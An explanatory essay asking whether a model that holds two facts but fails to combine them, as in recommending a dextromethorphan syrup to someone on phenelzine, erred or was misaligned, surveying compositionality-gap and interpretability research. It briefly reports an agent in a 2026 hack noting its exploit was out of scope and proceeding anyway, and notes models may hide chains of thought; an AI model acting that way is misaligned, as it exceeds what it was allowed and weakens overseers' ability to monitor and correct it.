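# Did the model know better? Unmade inferences, logical omniscience and the blame for AI failures

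## The argument that a model knew better

Engineers train large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models hold a great deal of information, and when one does something harmful, investigators often find that it had every fact it needed to avoid the harm. Many conclude that the model knew what it was doing, and that the problem lies in its aims rather than its abilities. This "knew-better argument" assumes that whoever knows some facts also knows what follows from them, an assumption philosophers have long distrusted.

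Suppose a woman tells a model that she takes phenelzine, an old antidepressant, and asks what to buy for a dry cough. The model recommends a syrup containing dextromethorphan, a common cough suppressant. Phenelzine is a monoamine oxidase inhibitor (MAO inhibitor), and people on these drugs must not take dextromethorphan because the combination can cause a potentially fatal reaction called serotonin syndrome. Afterwards, an investigator repeatedly asks the same model what class of drug phenelzine is and whether people on MAO inhibitors may take dextromethorphan. The model answers both questions correctly every time.

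The knew-better argument about this case runs as follows.

1. The model knew that phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor, and it knew that people on MAO inhibitors must not take dextromethorphan.
2. Together these facts imply that the syrup would endanger a woman on phenelzine.
3. So the model knew that the syrup would endanger her.
4. The model could have recommended something else.
5. So the model's aims were at fault.

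Most of this argument is easy to grant. The investigator's questions support step 1, step 2 is a short piece of logic, and a model that can name one cough remedy can presumably name another. The weak step is step 3, which moves from what the facts imply to what the model knew. Let K mean "the model knows that", let p and q be the two facts about drugs, and let r be the danger to the woman. Steps 1 and 2 establish K(p), K(q), and that p and q together imply r, but they don't establish K(r). That requires a further principle on which knowledge carries over from premises to their consequences. Philosophers call this a closure principle, and it comes in stronger and weaker versions.

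Without step 3 the rest of the argument collapses. It remains true that the model could have printed the name of a different syrup, but a man who treads on a buried mine could also have put his foot down a yard to the left. The ability to do otherwise tells against someone's aims only if they saw a reason to do otherwise. A model that aimed at nothing except relieving the woman's cough, and that never put the two facts together, would have recommended the same syrup. (Even with step 3 in place, step 5 needs some care. A model might register the danger and mistake the question for a quiz about cough remedies.)

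Some accusations need no closure principle, because the model wrote out the damning conclusion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents involved in the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing, and proposed to continue. Anyone who blames that agent has direct evidence for the equivalent of step 3. The cough syrup case contains two facts but no sentence that connects them.

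### How a model puts two facts together

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model runs the text so far through the layers of its network, which produces a probability for every possible next token. One such run is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps of computation, however hard the question is. Researchers call it latent reasoning when a model combines facts within these passes, without writing down any intermediate steps.

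The model can instead write the steps out before the answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Its later passes take in what it has already written, so a conclusion from one line can serve as a premise for the next. Outsiders can also examine the chain of thought when they want to know how a model reached an answer, although, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, future models may learn to omit, shape or hide it.

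Researchers often use trivia to study how models combine facts. The answers to "Who sang 'Imagine'?" (John Lennon) and "Who was John Lennon's mother?" (Julia Lennon) are single-hop facts, which a model can recall in one step. "Who was the mother of the singer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining the two facts. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the facts but isn't named in the question. With a chain of thought, a model can write down "John Lennon" and continue from there. If it has to answer at once, it must get from the song to the singer to the mother by latent reasoning alone.

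The phenelzine case has the same structure. The bridge is the class of MAO inhibitors, which neither the woman's message nor the model's reply mentions. Her request is harder than the trivia in one respect. Someone who asks about the singer's mother has already posed the two-hop question, but the woman only asked what to buy for a cough. To avoid the harm, the model had to raise the question of whether phenelzine and dextromethorphan are safe to take together, as well as answer it.

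### What hangs on the verdict

If the model never connected the two facts, it failed through incompetence, meaning it lacked an ability or a piece of knowledge, whatever its aims. If it recognized the danger and recommended the syrup anyway, something is wrong with its aims, which calls for a different repair.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It sorts risks by the kind of remedy each one needs. For the risks it calls mistakes, a major part of the remedy is a more capable system. Developers can also keep AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme, pass its actions through a separate safety check (a "shield") before they take effect, and deploy it in careful stages. For misalignment, the paper proposes better oversight during training, so that the model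 learns the right aims, followed by monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

The two lists overlap a little. A program that checks every recommendation against a database of drug interactions would stop the syrup whether the model missed an inference or had bad aims. Making the model more capable would help if it had missed an inference, but would make a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. Retraining the aims of a model that was already trying to help would be wasted effort, because it would do nothing about the missed inference.

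The diagnosis also affects how worried people should be. Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan. CSIS places AI failures on a scale that starts with ordinary errors, such as false statements that a model produces by accident. The middle of the scale covers cases in which a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because doing so advances some objective. The far end covers lasting objectives incompatible with human control, which no study has demonstrated in a deployed frontier model. CSIS worries that without clearer distinctions policymakers will either overreact or do nothing. The same syrup recommendation could belong at the mild end of the scale or somewhere in the middle, depending on step 3.

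*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about whether very capable models will tend to fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. Across all the tasks and frontier models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. Hägele and colleagues expect occasional industrial accidents in the future and think the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

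That is a reason to begin an investigation with some doubt about step 5, but it cannot settle an individual case. Incoherence is also a poor proxy for a missed inference, because a model that missed the same inference every time might consistently recommend dextromethorphan to every phenelzine patient who asked.

### Intent alignment and the Codex conditions

Researchers have been separating aims from ability for years, and their definitions do not agree about the cough syrup.

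Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano used the more specific name intent alignment. The definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or ability, so knowing more would make an AI better but not more aligned. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible. Such an assistant is still aligned if they misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to recognise a bad side effect, or recognise the side effect without realising that the employer would mind. An assistant who buys apples because they believe the employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges.

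By this standard, a model that recommended the syrup because it had not connected the two facts is aligned, but it is hard to establish that this was the reason. Christiano described the definition as "extremely imprecise", in part because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. Inferring the motive from the training objective seems to be a mistake. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that any given human is trying to maximise it.

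Three years later a team mostly at OpenAI looked for something that experimenters could measure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. Informally, they called a system misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. A system without the ability is merely incompetent. They then gave conditions sufficient for intent misalignment. A model meets them if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and if it is

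- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The argument depends on the word "capable", which Chen and colleagues define broadly to include latent capacities. A model was already capable of a behaviour if a better prompt, fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used, or direct modification of the network brings it out, provided that the technique draws on an existing ability and does not add a new one. A model also counts as capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first.

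Their experiment shows why they wanted the clause. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or had subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. The gap was wider for larger models, and telling Codex to write correct code regardless helped only a little. Codex had learned to continue text in keeping with what came before, so it tended to follow buggy code with more buggy code. Someone who judged its ability by those outputs alone would have underrated it.

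Chen and colleagues concluded that they had found misalignment. The evidence for the first condition is good, since the same model wrote better code when given correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction. They also considered another possible explanation, that buggy prompts were so unlike the training data that Codex could not write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code in the training data contains plenty of similar bugs.

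Whether the syrup case meets the conditions depends on what the model was capable of. The woman would prefer a safe remedy, and the model can name one. To distinguish her from a customer who can safely take dextromethorphan, it has to work out that phenelzine rules the drug out, which it did not do at the time. If it does so whenever someone tells it to reason step by step, then it had the latent capacity, so it was "capable" of drawing the distinction and its failure counts as intent misalignment. On Christiano's definition, the same failure was an honest error. The latent-capacity clause works much as a closure principle does in step 3, since it treats a conclusion within the model's reach as one the model already had. The clause may not have been meant to support so strong a result. Chen and colleagues did not present their conditions as a definitive account of alignment, and they acknowledge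 in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

### Misalignment in 2025 and 2026

More recent definitions of misalignment either require knowledge or refer to neither knowledge nor aims. For Shah and colleagues, misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. If the system did not know that its outputs would have harmful consequences the developers did not intend, the harm is a mistake. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

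How this test applies to the syrup depends on what "knowingly" covers. Shah and colleagues deliberately define the term broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that is therefore present in the system or in its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from the network's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie outside the system. If an AI jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

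If a probe could detect "dangerous combination" in the network while the model was recommending the syrup, then the model knew, in this sense. If the network held the two facts but had not combined them, the definition gives no clear answer. The system could in principle have predicted the danger, which suggests misalignment. But one of Shah and colleagues' own examples of a mistake suggests the opposite. An AI system took a sarcastic remark seriously and advised adding glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. That system very probably held the information that glue is not food. If this was a mistake, then holding the relevant facts does not amount to knowing of the harm, and the definition needs to specify how easily a system must be able to reach a conclusion before it counts as known.

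Broader definitions avoid the difficulty by not mentioning knowledge. CSIS considers an AI system misaligned, at a basic level, when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This includes the mundane case of a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to Großmann's summary, the working definitions of OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

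A broad definition is sensible for reporting incidents, since a company can file a report before anyone understands why the model did what it did. But "misaligned" in this sense implies nothing about the model's aims. A reader who takes the word in an incident report to mean that the model had bad intentions has accepted step 5 without going through the other four.

Großmann also objects to inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Intentions are hard to observe and easy to reconstruct after the event, so almost any harmful result can later be called "unintended". Misalignment then becomes an untestable explanation for every failure. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. This might have been perfectly aligned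 behaviour by the standards of the time. But if Transformers went on to cause severe harm, anyone judging by outcomes would call the system misaligned decades later. Großmann wants investigators to set the target in advance, much as courts in negligence cases judge an action by what was knowable at the time.

The target is easy to identify in the phenelzine case, because nobody who asks for a cough remedy wants a dangerous one. Hindsight can still distort the judgement of what the model knew. The model had only a question about a cough, but an investigator who opens the file after the woman has fallen ill sees phenelzine and dextromethorphan side by side, with the interaction already stated, so the inference looks too short for anyone to miss.

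## Measuring the gap between known facts and their combination

Step 3 of the knew-better argument fails in every case where a model holds two facts and doesn't combine them. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with trivia. They ask a model a two-hop question and, separately, the two single-hop questions behind it. They then drop every case in which the model got a single hop wrong, because ignorance may explain the failure there. The compositionality gap is the share of the remaining two-hop questions that the model still gets wrong:

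gap = (number with both hops right and the combination wrong) ÷ (number with both hops right)

The gap is 1 − P(combination right | both hops right), the probability that a model gets the combination wrong given that it gets both hops right. If the gap were zero, step 3 would be a safe inference about trivia, since a model that got both facts right would always get their combination right. If the gap were 50%, an investigator who had confirmed both facts and applied step 3 would be wrong half the time.

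### A worked example

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 chains of facts for a study of individual neurons. One chain leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Before looking at any neurons, Yavuz checked whether three small language models, each with one to two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), could answer questions based on the chains.

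| Model | First hop right | Second hop right | Combination right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8/20 = 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9/20 = 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 37% or 42% |

The gap is easy to calculate for the first two models, because they answered every hop correctly. Llama missed one hop, which leaves 19 chains in the denominator. If all 12 of its correct combinations are among those 19, the gap is 7/19. If one of the 12 is the chain whose first hop it missed, the gap is 8/19.

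The models often went wrong by stopping at the bridge. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model would answer "Denmark". The wording mattered too. When Yavuz rephrased the two-hop questions, Qwen got 14 right, which brings its gap down to 30%. Gemma got 11 right in both wordings, but only nine of them were the same chains. So there were two chains that Gemma could combine only in the first wording and two that it could combine only in the second. It would be misleading to say of any of these four that Gemma "could not" put the facts together. (Twenty chains is also a very small sample. A true gap anywhere from about 20% to 60% could easily produce eight misses.)

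Many studies report only raw accuracy, the share of all two-hop questions that a model gets right. This is a different quantity. Let h be the share of questions for which the model knows both hops, g the gap, and u its success rate on the questions where it doesn't know both. Then

accuracy = h(1 − g) + (1 − h)u

Suppose a model scores 60% and never gets a question right by luck, so that u is zero. If it knows both hops of every question, its gap is 40%. If it knows both hops for only 60% of the questions, its gap is zero, because every failure comes from not knowing a hop. Only failures in the gap are relevant to step 3.

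### Larger models and reasoning models

Ofir Press and colleagues named the gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI models in several sizes, on questions about celebrities. Each question led from a celebrity to a birthplace or year of birth, and then to a further fact, such as the country's calling code or that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. The questions were meant to pair facts that are common separately but that few people would write down together. The gap was roughly 40% and did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models answered more of these combined questions correctly, but their knowledge of single facts improved faster.

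This result was unwelcome to anyone who hoped that scale alone would fix the problem, but it came from models that are now very old. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models with 18 tasks, some unrelated to trivia. A model might have to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the model had to answer straight away.

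A Llama 3 model with three billion parameters had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. To compare models, Khandelwal and Pavlick averaged the gap over four of the tasks. In the Llama 3 family, it fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% to 49%. Each increase in size narrowed the gap by less than the one before, and the largest Llama model did no better than one with 70 billion parameters.

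Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested two reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, against 41% for its direct counterpart. The comparison is rough because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. Even with up to 2,000 tokens to reason about a two-step problem, the reasoning models sometimes got each step right separately but the whole problem wrong.

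Results from 2026 cover most of the possible range, so no single figure describes the gap. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual test, models knew both facts but failed to combine them on at most 18% of two-hop questions. In *Omanic* (2026), when models knew every hop and answered directly, they got about 60% of the longer questions right, a gap of about 40%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked for the birthday of a person's friend, where the friend was one of 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group of people, models that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday almost never combined the two. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes the failures in earlier literature as unstable across domains and settings.

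### Shortcuts, guesses and the SOCRATES questions

Some of this scatter comes from models answering correctly without combining facts. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so the model has read her name next to "United States" many times and might answer correctly from that association without identifying the year. It might also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about host countries.

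The example comes from Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. They searched a large public body of training text for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer to each of the celebrity questions from Press and colleagues. They found at least one for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of questions about the capital of a celebrity's country of birth. Since shortcuts let a model answer correctly where it would otherwise fail, the true gap in GPT-3 was probably larger than 40%.

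Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions, to close off these routes. They chose facts that are well known separately but unlikely to appear together, and avoided cases where a name suggests the answer, such as the country where the University of Washington is located. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of them.

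During testing, if a model answered correctly, the experimenters asked again with the key information missing, such as with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. A model that still gave the right answer may have been guessing, so they dropped the question for that model. They also dropped answers in which the model wrote out the bridge or listed several candidates, and counted only questions for which the model had answered both single hops correctly. The gap is 1 minus the resulting success rate.

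The success rate was about three times as high on a comparison set with the same mix of question types but none of these precautions. The test for guessing may be slightly too strict, because it removes only correct answers. A model that combined the facts properly gets no credit if the obvious guess was also right.

Of the 41 models, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which combined 8.4% of the facts it knew, and GPT-4o, which combined 7.6%. Those averages conceal an enormous contrast. When the bridge was a country, both models succeeded more than 80% of the time. When it was a year, they succeeded about 6% of the time. About 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge, so the overall figure is in effect the figure for years. With a different mix of questions, the same models could have looked competent. (The country figure rests on 166 questions at most, so it is less precise.)

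"Born in France, whose anthem is the Marseillaise" and "born in 1984, when Los Angeles held the Olympics" have the same logical form. An investigator who had seen GPT-4o handle the first kind of inference might reasonably conclude that it could chain two facts, and then wrongly accuse it of ignoring a conclusion of the second kind.

When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o write a chain of thought, its success rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the difference between countries and years mostly disappeared. Models rarely failed with a chain of thought on questions they had answered correctly without one.

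### What counts as knowing the hops

The measured gap can also be too large. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once but get it wrong when it is reworded, so its failure on the two-hop question may be a failure of memory rather than inference. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore counted a fact as known only if a model gave it consistently across several paraphrases. This requirement excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that would have passed an ordinary check, and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

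The gap remained after the correction in most of the models. Yu and colleagues compared three models with similarly reliable knowledge of historical dates. When the models knew the dates of two events and were asked which came first, one never failed, one failed 12% of the time and one failed 47% of the time. Each figure is based on about 20 questions, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance alone. The models had received different kinds of further training after their initial training on text, and how well they knew single facts did not predict how well they combined them. The investigator in the phenelzine case was right to ask both questions repeatedly, and would have done better still to vary the wording.

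Experimenters can avoid both shortcuts and unreliable recall by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about characters' spouses and birthplaces. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They could work out where Russ's spouse was born when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

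The same models succeeded when both invented facts had appeared in one training document or in the prompt, so this failure doesn't show that models can't do latent two-hop reasoning at all. They also often succeeded when only one fact was invented. For example, a model that had learned in fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that experiments with invented facts can produce spurious failures, just as experiments with real facts can produce spurious successes. Frontier models acquire most of their knowledge in their original training, not in fine-tuning, so the results with real facts seem the better guide to their behaviour.

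### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

An agent often has some of the relevant facts in front of it, in a file it has opened or a message from its user. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its questions chain one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" It tested large open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. In the memory condition, it kept a chain only if the model could answer each step as a separate question, so the results measure how often a model answers the full question when it can answer every step.

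On two-hop questions answered from memory, the models succeeded 37% to 64% of the time, leaving a gap of 36% to 63%. With four or more hops, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. In another condition, the prompt stated all the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains. The models then answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. Their success rate fell as the chains grew longer, and the best model, Kimi, answered 29% correctly at six hops.

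The study, from October 2026, is the most recent conditional measurement of this kind. Its controls against shortcuts are weaker than those of SOCRATES. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose non-adjacent members have a direct link in Wikidata, but did not search training text for documents that mention both ends. Some successes from memory may therefore be shortcuts, and the real gap may be wider.

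Models can fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network as a list of connections and asked for a point exactly two steps from a starting point. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain, because the model also has to rule out points directly connected to the start.

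Small models can fail even at chains. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to eight billion parameters from scratch and gave them three birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to complete a sentence about the year of Bob's birth. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of irrelevant text. The models had only their initial training on text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The result is weak evidence about frontier models, but many cheap AI products run on models of about this size.

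### Frontier models without a chain of thought

The best models in the SOCRATES tests date from 2024, and frontier models have improved much since then. The clearest evidence comes from questions that use a number to link unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few documents discuss Tesla and radon together, and a model that always guessed the most common answer would score below 5%.

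GPT-4, answering at once, got 9.7% of such two-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and at four hops every model was at or near chance. (Gemini 3 Pro has no switch for turning its reasoning off. The test counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.)

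The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens placed after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The model cannot use them to write down an intermediate result, but they give it more computation before it answers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three. Opus 4 fell from 31% to 17% on two hops and from 7% to 5% on three. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

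Whether a model can combine two facts depends partly on how much text, relevant or not, comes between the question and the answer. An agent in the middle of a long task usually has plenty of such text, so asking it a bare question afterwards may underestimate what it could have inferred during the task.

All these scores are raw accuracies. The single hops were checked for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of them right. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the combined questions, so it got less than 31% of the two-hop questions right. Since it got nearly all the single hops right, its gap must have been more than two thirds. For Gemini 3 Pro, the formula gives only an upper limit of about 40% for the two-hop gap, assuming lucky guesses were rare. The gap was smaller if Gemini lacked some of the facts.

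How familiar the facts are also matters, but the effect differs between models. On a subset limited to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini may be unusually good at remembering who won which award, which the subset didn't ask about.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra again raised the number of steps a model could combine without reasoning tokens. The table shows how often it and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved a riddle that grows by one step in each row. To solve the shortest version, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and find the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description. Both models were told to answer immediately, and neither used any reasoning tokens.

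| How the riddle identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each cell comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, and there were only 24 questions, so these percentages are more illustrations than measurements. Nobody checked separately whether the models knew each hop, but comparing the nested riddles partly makes up for that. Astra solved the version that begins with Ulm 62% of the time and the version that begins with Einstein's birthplace 20% of the time. Astra had very probably learned where Einstein was born, so most of that drop must come from the extra step. Across all 24 questions, Astra's limit seemed to be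 about four or five hops when at least one of the facts was fairly obscure, and Sol's about two or three.

Obscure facts seem to be a large part of the difficulty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, while an earlier model, GPT-5.5, scored 63%. A fixed limit on the number of steps therefore can't explain why Astra usually fails at six hops in another setting.

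### Reasoning measured in minutes

A broader test than chains of trivia compares models with people. Ward, Gould and Woodruff made this comparison in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several partner programmes. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas, and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. A model's time horizon is the time a person typically needs for a question that the model gets right half the time.

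For GPT-5.5 the horizon was about three minutes, and it had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent thought may be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power. The horizon doesn't apply equally to every kind of problem, so this figure doesn't establish that the model could notice that one drug is dangerous in combination with another, even though a person would need well under three minutes to do so.

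At the rate Ward and colleagues found, models would have reached a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. Astra has very likely passed that already. The follow-up puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range from eight minutes to an hour.

That estimate is shaky because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of questions, which left too few hard questions to show where its ability runs out. The testers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and arrived at about 19 minutes. Without the imaginary sets, the same calculation gave two and a half hours. One critic, in the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, saw no good reason to assume zeros, and preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon but that it would be somewhere above eight minutes. This seems right, because Astra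 solved 100% of one set of causal reasoning problems and 15% of a set of KenKen number puzzles, and we can learn little about any particular inference from an average over such different results.

Filler tokens had equally uneven effects on Astra. Adding 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, while adding 10 lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming by about 14 points.

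Time horizons are also raw accuracies. When a model fails a question, the score doesn't show whether it lacked a fact, lacked a method or failed to combine facts it knew. Time horizons show that latent reasoning is improving quickly, but they cannot measure the gap between knowing facts and combining them.

### How good an excuse remains

Being unable to combine the facts is a weak excuse for a model that reasoned about the question in a chain of thought. With chain of thought, GPT-4o already combined more than 90% of the facts it knew, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the Tesla-style questions right when it could reason first. The excuse is also weak for a large model that had all the facts in its prompt and needed to link only two or three of them.

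The excuse that a model knew the facts but failed to combine them is much more plausible when the model had to answer at once and recall the facts from memory. At two hops, it is credible for the open models of late 2026, which missed between a third and two thirds of such combinations, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which missed more. It is barely credible for GPT-6 Astra if the facts are familiar. At three hops, it is still credible for most models, but Astra solved the three-step riddle every time. From about five hops, or somewhat fewer if one of the facts is obscure, even Astra fails often enough that an investigator should take the excuse seriously. These rates describe whole classes of question, so an individual failure needs its own test, such as a matched question in which nothing is at stake.

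By this standard, missing the cough syrup interaction looks like a poor result for a frontier model. The chain has two hops, both facts are in standard pharmacology textbooks, and plenty of documents mention phenelzine and dextromethorphan together, so a model might not need the intermediate step. If someone had asked whether the two drugs are safe together, a wrong answer from Astra would be surprising. But the woman did not ask that, and the compositionality gap does not measure how often a model fails to combine two facts unprompted when it could combine them on request.

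## Why models fail to combine facts they hold

The compositionality gap measures how often models miss inferences, but not where each inference fails. The location matters in the cough syrup case because a model that never connected phenelzine to MAO inhibitors had less information to act on than one that made the connection but failed to recall what people on those drugs must avoid. Some researchers look for the point of failure by examining the internal activity of trained models as they answer two-hop questions. Others train small models from scratch to see what teaches them to combine facts.

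### Two lookups in a fixed order

A transformer represents each token in the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates these lists layer by layer. Llama 3 has 32 layers in its eight-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each hidden state separately. The MLPs appear to hold much of the model's knowledge about the world. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to choose the next token.

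Information can only travel up this stack. If layer 20 computes that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, layer 21 can use the result, but layer 10 has already run. Even when the model processes later tokens, only layers 21 and above can use layer 20's result. The model can get the result to the lower layers only by writing it out in a chain of thought, because the words it writes enter at the first layer like any others.

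On the standard account, a model without a chain of thought completes "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" in two stages. Early layers look up the performer at the word "Imagine", so the hidden state there represents John Lennon. Attention then carries this to the last word, "is", where later layers look up Lennon's spouse and produce "Yoko Ono".

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, some of whom later built SOCRATES, ran an early test of this account in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They examined three Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first lookup, they changed the song. If a model identifies the singer internally, replacing "Thriller" with "Superstition" should make its hidden state point more strongly towards "Stevie". This happened in 71% of cases for the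 smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test the second lookup, the researchers nudged the hidden state further towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did so only 61% to 65% of the time. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using the identification, which may be why the gap in GPT-3 did not shrink with size.

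These percentages come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they flatter the account a little. The results also depended heavily on the kind of fact. For up to 12 of the 52 types, both stages showed up in more than 64% of prompts, while other types gave almost no sign of them. (The abstract puts the figure at 80%, but the threshold in the analysis is 80% of 80%.)

### Bridges that form too late

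*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared successes with failures in six models. In every failure it studied, the model could answer each single-fact question but not the question that combined them, which is known as the compositionality gap. The study also dropped questions that a model could answer with the song or the word "performer" missing.

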